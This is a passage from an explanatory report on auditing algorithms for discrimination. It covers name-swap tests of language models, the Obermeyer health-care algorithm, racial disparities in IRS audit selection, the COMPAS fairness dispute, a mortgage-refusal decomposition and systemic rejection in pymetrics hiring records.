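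Bai and colleagues also found that the scores were linked to biased decisions. When GPT-4 had to suggest which of two people should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one, it tended to suggest the executive job for the person with a typically white name. Across many stereotypes, the odds of a biased decision were about 2.7 times as high at a score of 1 as at a score of 0. If the chance of a biased decision were 50% at a score of 0, it would be about 73% at a score of 1.

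Several differences could explain why the two experiments disagree. Abdullah X gave the models detailed evidence about each applicant, so a surname was less likely to affect the result. Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write two short profiles and then assign each person a role, with choices designed to match the stereotypes. To calculate the link between the word test and the decision, they put both in the same request, so the first answer may have influenced the second. The bias was smaller when they asked for a yes or no about one person instead of a comparison. An association may therefore matter most when a model has to choose between people and has little other information about them.

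An offensive output is therefore good evidence of an association but much weaker evidence of discrimination in decisions. If a chatbot describes a nationality as dangerous, that is a reason to test a hiring tool built on the same model, especially if recruiters use it to compare applicants they know little about, but it does not predict the result. Polite output is also weak evidence that a model's decisions are fair, since GPT-4 praised African Americans when asked about them openly and still penalised their dialect. An insult can also harm the people who read it, even if the model never makes a decision about them.

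### What a name stands for

Most paired tests use names to indicate race, but names can also suggest age and social class. Linda was a popular name for American girls in the 1940s and Emma in the 2000s, so swapping one for the other changes the applicant's apparent age. Testers can reduce this problem by stating the applicant's age or graduation year. Social class is harder to control. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that the names they used also suggested class, and that their design could not separate its effect from that of race.

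A third set of names can help separate the effects of race and class. Suppose a model invites 30% of applicants with white names common in wealthy families, 27% with white names common in poor families and 26% with Black names common in poor families. A test that used only the first and last sets would show a racial gap of 4 percentage points, although 3 of those points come from class. Those 3 points could still matter for racial equality. If Black applicants more often have names that the model links with poverty, penalising such names works like Duke Power's diploma requirement, and the disadvantage is systemic rather than direct.

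The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu argue that no amount of matching will fully solve the problem. A paired test treats race like a drug in a medical trial, which researchers can give to one patient and withhold from an otherwise identical one. But in their view, a person's neighbourhood, schooling and family history, and the meanings people attach to them, are part of what makes race what it is, so it is incoherent to imagine changing race while everything else stays fixed.

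The same line on a résumé can also mean different things depending on the applicant's race. If a Black applicant and a white applicant both attended an expensive private school, a recruiter may see the first as exceptional and the second as ordinary. The recruiter then isn't comparing equivalent people, even though their résumés match word for word. To decide what should match, a tester already needs a view of what race is and which kinds of treatment are unfair, and Kohler-Hausmann and Hu argue that the experiment can't supply that view.

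Defenders of paired tests reply that the experiment changes a signal, such as the name on an application, not a person's race. The statisticians D. James Greiner and Donald Rubin, for example, proposed studying the effect of the race that a decision-maker perceives. This doesn't require imagining the same woman living as a member of another race, and the name's effect on the decision is real and measurable. An employer that rejects applications because of the name also has to explain why, whatever it thought the name meant.

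If this reply is right, the measurement is valid, but its interpretation is still open. A gap between two sets of names shows that the names affected the decision, but testers need further evidence to conclude that race was the reason. They can collect it by using other signals of race, such as membership of a Black professional association or an explicit statement of race. If all the signals produce a similar gap, class or the rarity of the names becomes a less likely explanation.

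Language models don't always give such consistent results. In Törnberg's experiments, Black names helped applicants slightly, while African American English hurt them badly. These results fit Kohler-Hausmann and Hu's view that race has no single effect that a clean enough test could isolate. They are also a practical reason to report "the effect of these names" instead of "the effect of race".

### What makes a result credible

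The easiest way to improve a test is to use several wordings and formats. Gan and colleagues compared ways of allocating 200 responses per model, judging each by how close it came to the average over their full set of 72,000. When all 200 responses used a single wording, the bias score was off by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Spreading them at random over many tasks and wordings cut the error to 1.9 points and the share of model pairs ranked in the wrong order from 21% to 5%.

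Wide coverage helps only if it includes the way people use the system. The full set in that comparison consisted of questions about stereotypes, so even a precise average over it could be a poor guide to how a hiring tool behaves. A test of such a tool should use realistic applications and the employer's own instructions and answer format. If the tool compares applicants, the test also has to vary their order.

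Testers should choose their main comparisons before they see any results, and correct for the number of comparisons they make. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons. Without a correction, 36 independent comparisons would have an 84% chance of producing at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level. In the Chilean experiment, Llama 4 Maverick favoured elite surnames for university places by half a point, a result that would arise by chance only about 1 time in 100. After correction for all the other comparisons, the figure was about 1 in 3. A researcher who published only that comparison could have claimed to have found class discrimination in university admissions.

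A finding of no bias needs checking, because a weak test can miss real bias. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to their triage data to test whether their method would detect them. It measured an artificial gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not distinguish gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. Their result for triage rankings is therefore evidence against a large bias, but little evidence against a small one.

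Readers also need to know which tests researchers added, changed or never ran. Vohra and Ravikiran disclose that they collected extra hiring rankings after seeing the first results, and keep these separate from the planned comparisons. Abdullah X had planned to repeat some of the runs, try the prompts in English and use a second provider for one model if spending stayed below $6.75. The main experiment and its repairs cost $7.10, so none of those checks took place, and the near-zero effects on decisions still need to be replicated.

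## Disparities in the records of deployed systems

Decision records, the stored inputs and outcomes of a system in use, often show how many real people the system has turned down, which experiments with invented applicants can't. They also cover disadvantages that enter a system through its data and don't change when an experimenter swaps an applicant's name.

In records, unlike in experiments, people's incomes and illnesses aren't assigned at random, so a gap between two groups can have many causes. Researchers disagree about which of these causes count as discrimination.

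### The health-care algorithm

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use commercial software to decide who would benefit most. Such tools score about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms. A large academic hospital gave them records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, including the algorithm's inputs, each patient's score, and the patient's later illnesses and costs. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who could enrol them.

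Among patients at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year without using race, on the assumption that the most expensive patients needed the most help. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were.

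All these patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty can still make it hard to reach a clinic or take time off work, that some doctors may treat Black patients differently, and that Black patients may trust the health system less.

If "equally qualified" means equally ill, this is systemic discrimination without any direct discrimination. A paired test would have found no difference, because changing a patient's race can't affect a score that ignores race. An auditor who checked only the cost predictions would also have passed the algorithm.

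No single patient's case would have revealed the problem either. If a Black woman with five chronic conditions just missed the threshold, some white patients with five conditions would have missed it too, and her score might have accurately forecast her costs. The bias appears only when someone compares the average health of many Black and white patients with the same score.

#### What a better target would change

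The study's best-known result is that removing the bias would raise Black patients' share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) attributes the whole increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. But the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, and no algorithm has that information in advance.

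For a more realistic estimate, the researchers trained three new algorithms on the hospital's records, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each algorithm.

| What the algorithm predicts | Black patients' share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
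| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Selecting patients by predicted illness instead of predicted total costs nearly doubled the share who were Black. The patients selected this way also had somewhat lower costs, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money.

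Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients at random among those with similar scores. By the paper's test, chance could easily explain the difference.

#### What has happened since

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The paper presents this as a first step towards a future version of the product, so the 84% reduction is a test result and doesn't show whether any patient's care changed.

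Routine checks have been slower to develop. In 2024, *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* noted that no agreed quantitative method yet existed for regularly assessing health algorithms in use. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, propose a metric for detecting bias in the health data developers use to build algorithms.

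Such a metric would also have to assess whether an algorithm's prediction target is appropriate. Ragnedda and Ruiu describe the 2019 algorithm as "competently predicting the wrong thing", and warn that an audit may certify an unequal policy if it begins after the institution has chosen the target.

### Who gets a tax audit

The choice of target also matters in US tax enforcement. (A "tax audit" here is a government check of a tax return, not a test of an AI system.) The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not collect data on race, and tax returns are private, so for a long time outsiders could not test suspicions of racial bias. Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* reports that this changed after President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess racial equity in their programmes, and Treasury economists then worked with a Stanford team.

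In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) analysed about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits for 2014, using names and addresses to estimate race. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The lower estimate reflects audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else. They found similar gaps in four other years between 2010 and 2018. *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in 2025.

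One possible explanation is the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. The IRS audits people who claim it more than four times as often as people who don't, and Black taxpayers claim it more often. But this accounts for only about a fifth of the gap in the main calculation. Most of the gap comes from differences among people who claim the credit, where the IRS audited Black claimants 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as others. (Other ways of dividing up the gap attribute anywhere from 32% to 83% of it to these differences.)

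Black claimants might also have made larger errors on their returns. Ordinary tax audits can't show whether they did, because they reveal errors only on the returns the IRS chose to check. The researchers therefore also used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected returns, which the IRS carries out to estimate how much tax people underreport. Black claimants did tend to underreport more, but the IRS still audited them more often than other claimants who underreported similar amounts.

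The researchers then used the random audits to simulate different ways of choosing returns, keeping the total number of audited claimants the same.

| How the returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
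| Largest predicted underreporting of tax, from any source | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underreporting of tax, from any source | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The racial gap reverses when the target changes from overclaimed credits to all underreported tax. The largest underreporting came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and these people were disproportionately non-Black. Black claimants more often listed a child who did not meet the rules (27%, compared with 16% of other claimants). The researchers suggest that family structure contributes, because the rules can prevent people from claiming an unmarried partner's child whom they help support.

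The IRS keeps the details of its selection process secret, so the simulations can't reproduce it exactly. But according to government documents, its main programme for auditing these claimants looks for ineligible credit claims, and the simulation with that target produces rates close to the actual ones. Since the process is largely automated and doesn't use race, the researchers think direct discrimination is unlikely.

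The IRS had a practical reason to focus on credits. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income cost about $370 on average, compared with $23 for other claimants. But the returns with the largest predicted underreporting contained an average of $10,164 in underreported tax, compared with $5,952 for those with the largest predicted overclaims. The difference of about $4,200 is far more than the extra cost of an audit, though the IRS would also need more trained staff, and it doesn't collect every dollar it finds.

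#### The agency's response

The IRS largely accepted the finding. In a letter to senators dated May 15, 2023, Commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote that the agency's own early research also suggested it might be auditing Black taxpayers more often than expected from their share of the population. Accounting Today's *IRS pledges to reduce bias in audits of Black taxpayers* noted that Werfel agreed even though the agency had no race data of its own. WRVO (2023) reported that the IRS would review the algorithms it used for anti-poverty credits.

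Werfel later told the Senate Finance Committee's chair that the IRS had begun changing those algorithms and would focus less on low-income taxpayers, according to the committee's *Readout of Briefing with IRS Commissioner Werfel*. The Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) describes one change. The IRS had been selecting a fixed number of cases throughout the tax season, even though late filers differ from early filers. It now adjusts its selection to find the most productive cases.

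None of these documents gives a new audit rate by race. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) found that the IRS audited the lowest earners as often as the highest, although underreporting rose with income. Hood (2026), in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*, reports that audits still focus overwhelmingly on those two groups. That makes it less likely that the racial gap has disappeared but doesn't show how large the gap is now, because the IRS could have changed which low-income people it audits.

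### Inferring race from names and addresses

Many organisations have no record of race, so they can't compare groups even if they want to. Elzayn and colleagues estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from the person's first name, surname and neighbourhood. For example, suppose 12% of the population is Black, which means odds of 12 to 88. If a taxpayer's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, the surname twice as common and the neighbourhood four times, the odds become

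$$\frac{12}{88} \times 3 \times 2 \times 4 \approx 3.3$$

or a probability of about 77%.

The multiplication assumes that the three clues are independent among people of the same race. If most people with that surname live in that neighbourhood, the surname adds little, and leaving it out reduces the probability to 62%. Only 4.4% of taxpayers had a probability of 90% or more of being Black, and 77% had a probability of 10% or less. The method also counted Black Hispanic and multiracial people as non-Black.

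Even accurate probabilities can give a wrong estimate of the gap. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 taxpayers. Neighbourhood A is 80% Black, and the IRS audits 3.6% of its Black residents and 1.6% of the others. Neighbourhood B is 20% Black, and the rates are 3.0% and 1.0%. Across both neighbourhoods, the IRS audits 3.48% of Black taxpayers and 1.12% of the others, a gap of 2.36 points.

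An analyst who doesn't know anyone's race sees only that the IRS audited 3.2% of A and 1.4% of B. There are two obvious ways to estimate the gap:

- Count each resident of A as 80% Black and 20% non-Black, and each resident of B the other way round. This gives a gap of only 1.08 points, because it mixes the two groups together.
- Draw a straight line through the two neighbourhoods and extend it to 0% and 100% Black. The audit rate rises by 1.8 points as the Black share rises by 60 points, which implies a gap of 3.0 points. This is too high, because everyone in A faces more tax audits, whatever their race.

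Elzayn and colleagues used the same two methods and report a range of 2.9 to 4.7. The true gap lies between the two estimates only under certain conditions, which they checked on about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to North Carolina voter records, where most people state their race. The conditions held for taxpayers overall and for those claiming the tax credit. For people who didn't claim it, the researchers could not confirm the upper limit, and the true gap in North Carolina was slightly above it.

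Inferred race can be good enough to measure a large gap across millions of people, but it's much less useful for measuring a small gap or deciding whether one person suffered discrimination. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) uses a new method to estimate racial gaps in tax deductions for mortgage interest.

### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

Even complete records can lead to opposite conclusions. COMPAS is a score that estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend after release. The news organisation ProPublica investigated it in 2016, and OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, counts that investigation among the early audits of algorithms.

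*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) summarises the dispute that followed. ProPublica showed that error rates differed by race among people with the same actual outcome, and accused the score's maker, Northpointe, of racial discrimination. Northpointe replied that the score was equally reliable for each race, because people with the same prediction were equally likely to reoffend.

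Both can be right. Suppose a system assesses 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 500 in group A and 200 in group B later reoffend. In both groups, the system flags 60% of those who reoffend, and 75% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 120 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
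| Share of flags that are correct | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, but a person in group A who won't reoffend is four times as likely to get one. This follows from the arithmetic. If $p$ is the share of a group who reoffend, $c$ the share of reoffenders the system flags and $v$ the share of flags that are correct, then

$$\text{false positive rate} = c \times \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v}$$

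When $c$ and $v$ are the same for both groups but $p$ differs, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the system flags no reoffenders or flags no one wrongly. To raise group B's rate to 20%, the system would have to wrongly flag 160 people in that group, and only 43% of its flags there would be correct. If it lowered group A's rate to 5% while keeping 75% of flags correct, it could flag only 15% of that group's reoffenders.

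Amsterdam's welfare model had the same conflict. Its false positive rate was higher for non-Dutch applicants, but its flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants. The city's figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch applicants in the test data deserved investigation, which helps explain how both could be true.

Choosing between the measures means deciding which errors matter most. A person who won't reoffend has reason to care about the false positive rate, since a wrong flag could mean more time in prison. A judge acting on a flag needs to know how often flags are correct.

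Neither measure can detect bias in the recorded outcomes. Loftus and colleagues give the example of police who are more likely to decide unfairly that people from minorities have violated parole. Suppose 30% of each group reoffends, but the police catch two-thirds of the reoffenders in one group and one-third in the other. The records would show reoffending rates of 20% and 10%, and a score that predicted those rates accurately would put the first group's risk at twice the second's. The health-care algorithm had a similar defect, because it predicted costs accurately but not illness.

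### Splitting a gap in mortgage refusals

In *Decomposing Discrimination*, Rajamanickam (2026), a researcher at a credit union, tried to separate the causes of a racial gap in mortgage lending. The study used public records of 89,465 mortgage applications to buy homes in New York State in 2022, drawn from the same federal data as the simulated mortgage complaints. Lenders refused 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of white applicants, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. Using a model that also accounts for neighbourhood and a sample of 30,000 applications, Rajamanickam estimated the gap at 7.9 points.

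If $d(g, m)$ is the refusal rate for people in group $g$ with financial profile $m$, the method divides the gap in two:

$$\text{direct part} = \sum_m \left[d(b,m) - d(w,m)\right] P(m \mid w)$$

$$\text{indirect part} = \sum_m d(b,m)\left[P(m \mid b) - P(m \mid w)\right]$$

The direct part compares Black and white applicants with the same finances, using the mix of profiles found among white applicants. The indirect part is the rise in refusals when Black applicants have their own mix of profiles instead of that one. (The full model makes both comparisons between people from similar neighbourhoods.)

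| Part of the gap | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Debts compared with income | 2.4 |
| Credit score | 1.6 |
| Income | 1.4 |
| Loan size compared with the home's value | 0.7 |
| All financial factors | 6.1 (77%) |
| Direct effect of race | 1.9 (23%) |

The direct effect is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 3.6 points. Rajamanickam calls 1.9 points a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination, but that holds only if the model omits no important factor. By the study's calculation, an omitted factor could explain the whole effect if it were linked to both race and refusal by a risk ratio of 1.68. Savings or job stability might be such a factor.

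The credit scores are a more serious problem. The public records don't include them, so Rajamanickam estimated them from the interest rate when a lender approved the loan and from the stated reason when it refused. Both come from the lender's own decision. If a lender wrongly cited bad credit when it refused Black applicants, Rajamanickam would have assigned them low scores and counted some direct discrimination as an effect of credit score. The estimated direct effect could therefore be too low, or it could be too high because of omitted factors.

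The 77% also doesn't measure systemic discrimination. Rajamanickam attributes the financial differences to structural inequality, which is plausible given the history of American housing and employment, but the study measures how these differences affect refusals, not where they came from. The study also doesn't show which applicants would have repaid equally reliably, so we can't tell how much of the gap is between equally qualified people. Its sample was not limited to lenders that use AI.

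### Which differences to control for

Researchers control for a factor by comparing only people who are alike in that respect. Lenders argue that without controls, ordinary differences in finances look like discrimination. Critics reply that the controls hide discrimination that has already affected those finances.

In the earlier example of a bank that based credit limits on mortgages, controlling for mortgages made the gap between husbands and wives disappear. Similarly, suppose a lender refuses people with high debts more often, regardless of race, and a larger share of Black applicants than white applicants have high debts. Controlling for debt would then make the racial gap in refusals disappear.

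Whether the gap was a false alarm depends on who repays. If people with high debts default more often, and by the same amount in both groups, the lender is responding to a real risk. But if Black borrowers with high debts repay as reliably as white borrowers with low debts, the lender is refusing equally qualified people, and controlling for debt hides this. The refusal figures are the same in both cases, so analyzing refusals alone cannot distinguish them.

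The hospital study revealed bias by controlling for illness, which controlling for predicted costs would have concealed. The tax study controlled for the amount of underreported tax, which is close to what a tax audit is meant to find, and a gap remained. These controls make both findings more convincing than a raw difference between groups. A control is much harder to defend if it comes from the decision itself, as Rajamanickam's credit scores do.

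Repayment would be the natural control for loans, but people whom a lender refuses have no chance to repay. Data on approved borrowers can't reliably show whether refused applicants would have repaid, because the lender chose whom to approve. The IRS avoids this problem by auditing some returns at random. A lender could similarly approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, but it would have to accept the extra defaults, and some of those borrowers could end up with debts they can't repay.

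## When many organisations use the same system

If one organisation wrongly turns down a borrower or job applicant, that person can normally try another. Trying again helps much less if both organisations use the same software. When many organisations make decisions with the same or similar algorithms, this is called an algorithmic monoculture. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can ruin every field planted with the same crop.

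Hiring is the best-studied example, because many employers buy screening software from a few vendors. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) notes that by May 2023 more than 60% of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue.

### How one flaw can shut people out

Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to the same ten employers, and every employer's software wrongly rejects 5% of them. The effect on applicants depends heavily on whether the employers use ten systems that make unrelated mistakes or all use the same one.

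| | Ten unrelated systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections at each employer | 50 | 50 |
| Wrongful rejections in total | 500 | 500 |
| People wrongly rejected at least once | about 400 | 50 |
| People wrongly rejected by all ten | almost certainly none | 50 |

The number of mistakes is the same, but with a shared system the same 50 people suffer all of them. An auditor who examined only one employer could not tell the two situations apart, because every employer makes 50 mistakes either way.

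A flaw in a shared system can shut a whole group out of a market. Suppose a screener has a coding error that discards applications from a women's college. If one small firm uses it, the college's graduates lose one opportunity, but if every large employer in an industry uses it, they lose access to much of the industry.

Systemic rejection occurs when every organisation a person applies to turns them down. It can happen without systemic discrimination. For example, a shared screener that penalised slow internet connections might reject the same people everywhere, whatever their race or sex.

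Most monocultures are partial. Employers may use different models from the same vendor, or models from different vendors that were trained on the same data. The models' mistakes then overlap without matching exactly, and measuring the overlap requires records from many employers.

### The pymetrics records

Bommasani and colleagues obtained such records from pymetrics, a vendor that screens applicants with online games. They cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

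Applicants played 12 or 16 short games designed to measure traits such as planning ability, trust and willingness to take risks. To build a model for a job, pymetrics took the game results of at least 50 people already doing that job for the employer and trained the model to distinguish them from random people in its database. The model then scored each applicant between 0 and 1. Those who scored above 0.5 got a "recommend" and the rest a "do not recommend". On average, the models gave 41.8% of applications a "do not recommend".

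A model trained on current employees could carry over disadvantage from past hiring. If the employer favoured one group, and members of that group tend to play the games slightly differently, the model could learn to score their style of play more highly. pymetrics said it tried to remove bias from every model it built, and an earlier outside audit of seven models supported this.

Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is therefore 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. Researchers from pymetrics had reached the same conclusion in their own pooled analysis.

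Bommasani and colleagues object that US guidelines assess discrimination job by job, because regulators wrote them to judge individual employers. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation for each position with at least 30 applicants from the group in question who had stated their race.

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions (after correction) |
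|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The correction uses the Benjamini–Hochberg method to limit the false alarms that hundreds of tests would produce. The method ranks the results from least to most likely to arise by chance and sets a stricter standard when fewer results are convincing. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results to about 5%, or roughly four of the 82 positions flagged for Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the uncorrected figures may matter too, since a regulator might investigate any employer whose own figures fail the rule.

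The flagged positions were popular. They received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one. (Stanford HAI's summary of the research, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives 26% for Black "applicants", but that is the share of applications.) If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have advanced. That implies an average gap in recommendation rates of about 29 percentage points, five times the pooled gap between Black and white applicants.

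### How pooling hides a gap, or creates one

Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, and 200 applicants from each group for each job, the gaps can cancel completely:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio of the less selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
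| Warehouse job | 140 of 200 (70%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.71 |
| Finance job | 80 of 200 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 220 of 400 (55%) | 220 of 400 (55%) | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, in opposite directions, and the pooled figures show perfect equality.

However, gaps in opposite directions were probably not the main reason the pymetrics figures looked so good, since only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants after correction. Averaging can also hide large gaps among small ones. If a quarter of applications from Black applicants face a gap of 29 percentage points and the rest face none, the average gap is about 7 points. With a selection rate of 58%, that gives an impact ratio of about 0.87, which passes.

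Grouping the positions by occupation still hid most of the adverse impact. The combined ratios fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where they were 0.65 for Black applicants, based on just eight positions, and 0.79 for Asian applicants, based on just ten.

Pooling data across jobs can also produce a gap between groups that doesn't exist within any job. Suppose a system recommends 80% of applicants for one job and 40% for another, regardless of race. If three-quarters of white applicants apply for the first job and three-quarters of Black applicants apply for the second, with the rest applying for the other job, the pooled rates are 70% and 50%. The impact ratio is 0.71, although the system recommends both groups at the same rate within each job. A vendor's pooled ratio therefore doesn't establish whether there are gaps within jobs, since a bad ratio can occur when there are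 none and a good ratio can occur when there are dozens.

### The significance test and small jobs

Separating the jobs has a cost, because each one has fewer applicants, which makes it harder for a gap to be statistically significant. Bommasani and colleagues used a standard test that divides the gap by the amount of random variation to expect in it:

$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

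Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two groups' selection rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are their numbers of applicants, and $\hat{p}$ is the selection rate of both groups combined. A $z$ of 1.96 or more counts as significant.

Suppose a job attracts 400 white and 100 Black applicants, and the software recommends 60% of the white applicants and 45% of the Black applicants. That makes 240 and 45 recommendations, so the combined rate is 285/500, or 0.57. The random variation to expect is

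$$\sqrt{0.57 \times 0.43 \times \left(\frac{1}{400}+\frac{1}{100}\right)} \approx 0.055$$

and $z$ is 0.15/0.055, or about 2.7. The impact ratio is 0.75, so the job shows adverse impact.

Another job has the same two selection rates but only 160 white and 40 Black applicants, so the random variation rises to about 0.088 and $z$ falls to about 1.7. This job is not flagged, even though the software treats the two groups no more equally.

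An employer with four jobs of the smaller size could pass all four tests. If an auditor combined them, $z$ would be about 3.4, far above the threshold. Testing jobs only one at a time can therefore miss a modest gap that recurs in all of them, which is what people usually mean by a systemic pattern. It is better to measure the gap within each job, then test the average of those gaps. This avoids the false gap that arises when groups apply for different jobs, and it still benefits from the larger combined sample. Gaps in opposite directions would still cancel out, so the auditor also needs to report the results for each job.

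The test also makes it too easy to find a gap, because the researchers compared each group with whichever group did best in that position, and the best result is partly luck. With three other groups to choose from, the chance of a false alarm in one position could rise from 2.5% to as much as 7.5% before correction. This may account for some of the flagged positions, but it can't explain a figure of 17.6% for Black applicants. It may explain more of the increase when the researchers divided each race by sex, because they then had more groups from which to pick the best. In that analysis, 43.8% of Black women's applications and 35.4% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against them.

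### Rejected everywhere

The records also track applicants across employers. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendations from the models, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten.

Some people will be rejected everywhere by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues compared these figures with what independent decisions would produce. If three positions have rejection rates of 50%, 40% and 30%, independent decisions would reject 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6%, of the people who apply to all three. The researchers did this calculation using the actual rejection rates of the positions people had applied to. For every number of applications, more people were rejected everywhere than would be expected if the decisions were independent.

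If every position independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, roughly 3% of people who applied to four positions and 0.02% of those who applied to ten would be rejected everywhere. The researchers' own baseline can be higher, because some people apply only to very selective positions. The relative difference is larger for ten applications, but only 522 applicants applied to exactly ten positions, so 4% is about 21 people. The 10% figure for four applications represents about 3,600 people.

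The same person might fail repeatedly for at least three reasons. The simplest is that two employers use the same model, which guarantees the same score. The researchers found 42 models that different companies shared, but very few applicants encountered the same one twice.

Stored game results probably matter more. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused a person's results for 330 days. Someone who played badly because of a headache or a noisy room would be judged on those results in every application that used pymetrics during that time. Different models might weigh the results differently, but they would all use the same ones.

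The remaining explanation is that applicants differ in ability. Suppose employers decide independently, but each rejects 20% of strong applicants and 64% of weak ones, and there are equal numbers of both. The average rejection rate is 42%. If every applicant had that same chance of rejection, 3.1% of people who apply to four jobs would be rejected by all four, but with this difference in ability, 8.5% would be. Differences in ability could therefore explain most of the gap between 3.1% and the observed 10%, even if the employers shared no software.

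Bommasani and colleagues tried to address this by repeating their analysis on the invented applications that Kline and colleagues sent to large US companies. The results were close to what would be expected if the employers had decided independently. For example, among invented applicants with two applications, 58.2% heard from neither employer, compared with an expected 57.7%. The researchers conclude that the extra rejections may be a distinctive feature of centralised screening.

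But Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing, which weakens the comparison, because differences in applicant strength could not cause repeated rejections. Real applicants to the same companies might have been rejected repeatedly as often as pymetrics's applicants were. A more direct test would let some applicants replay the games for every application. If systemic rejection then fell sharply, the stored results were responsible for much of it.

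#### Applying to more jobs

People might fail everywhere because they apply to the wrong jobs. To test this, the researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, as if each person had applied for every job. Each of the 939 applicants with usable results received at least 52 recommendations.

Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also ran a more realistic test. They gave each applicant the models that had assessed other people who applied for the same jobs, which raised the average from 1.2 models per applicant to 145. They then drew different numbers of models from each person's set. It took 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection by every model below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

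About 84% of the 3.4 million applicants in the records applied for only one position screened by pymetrics, and just 19 applied for 20 or more. Applicants may also have applied for jobs that pymetrics didn't screen. A recommendation only moves an applicant to the next stage, where a recruiter can still reject them.

### What the records leave open

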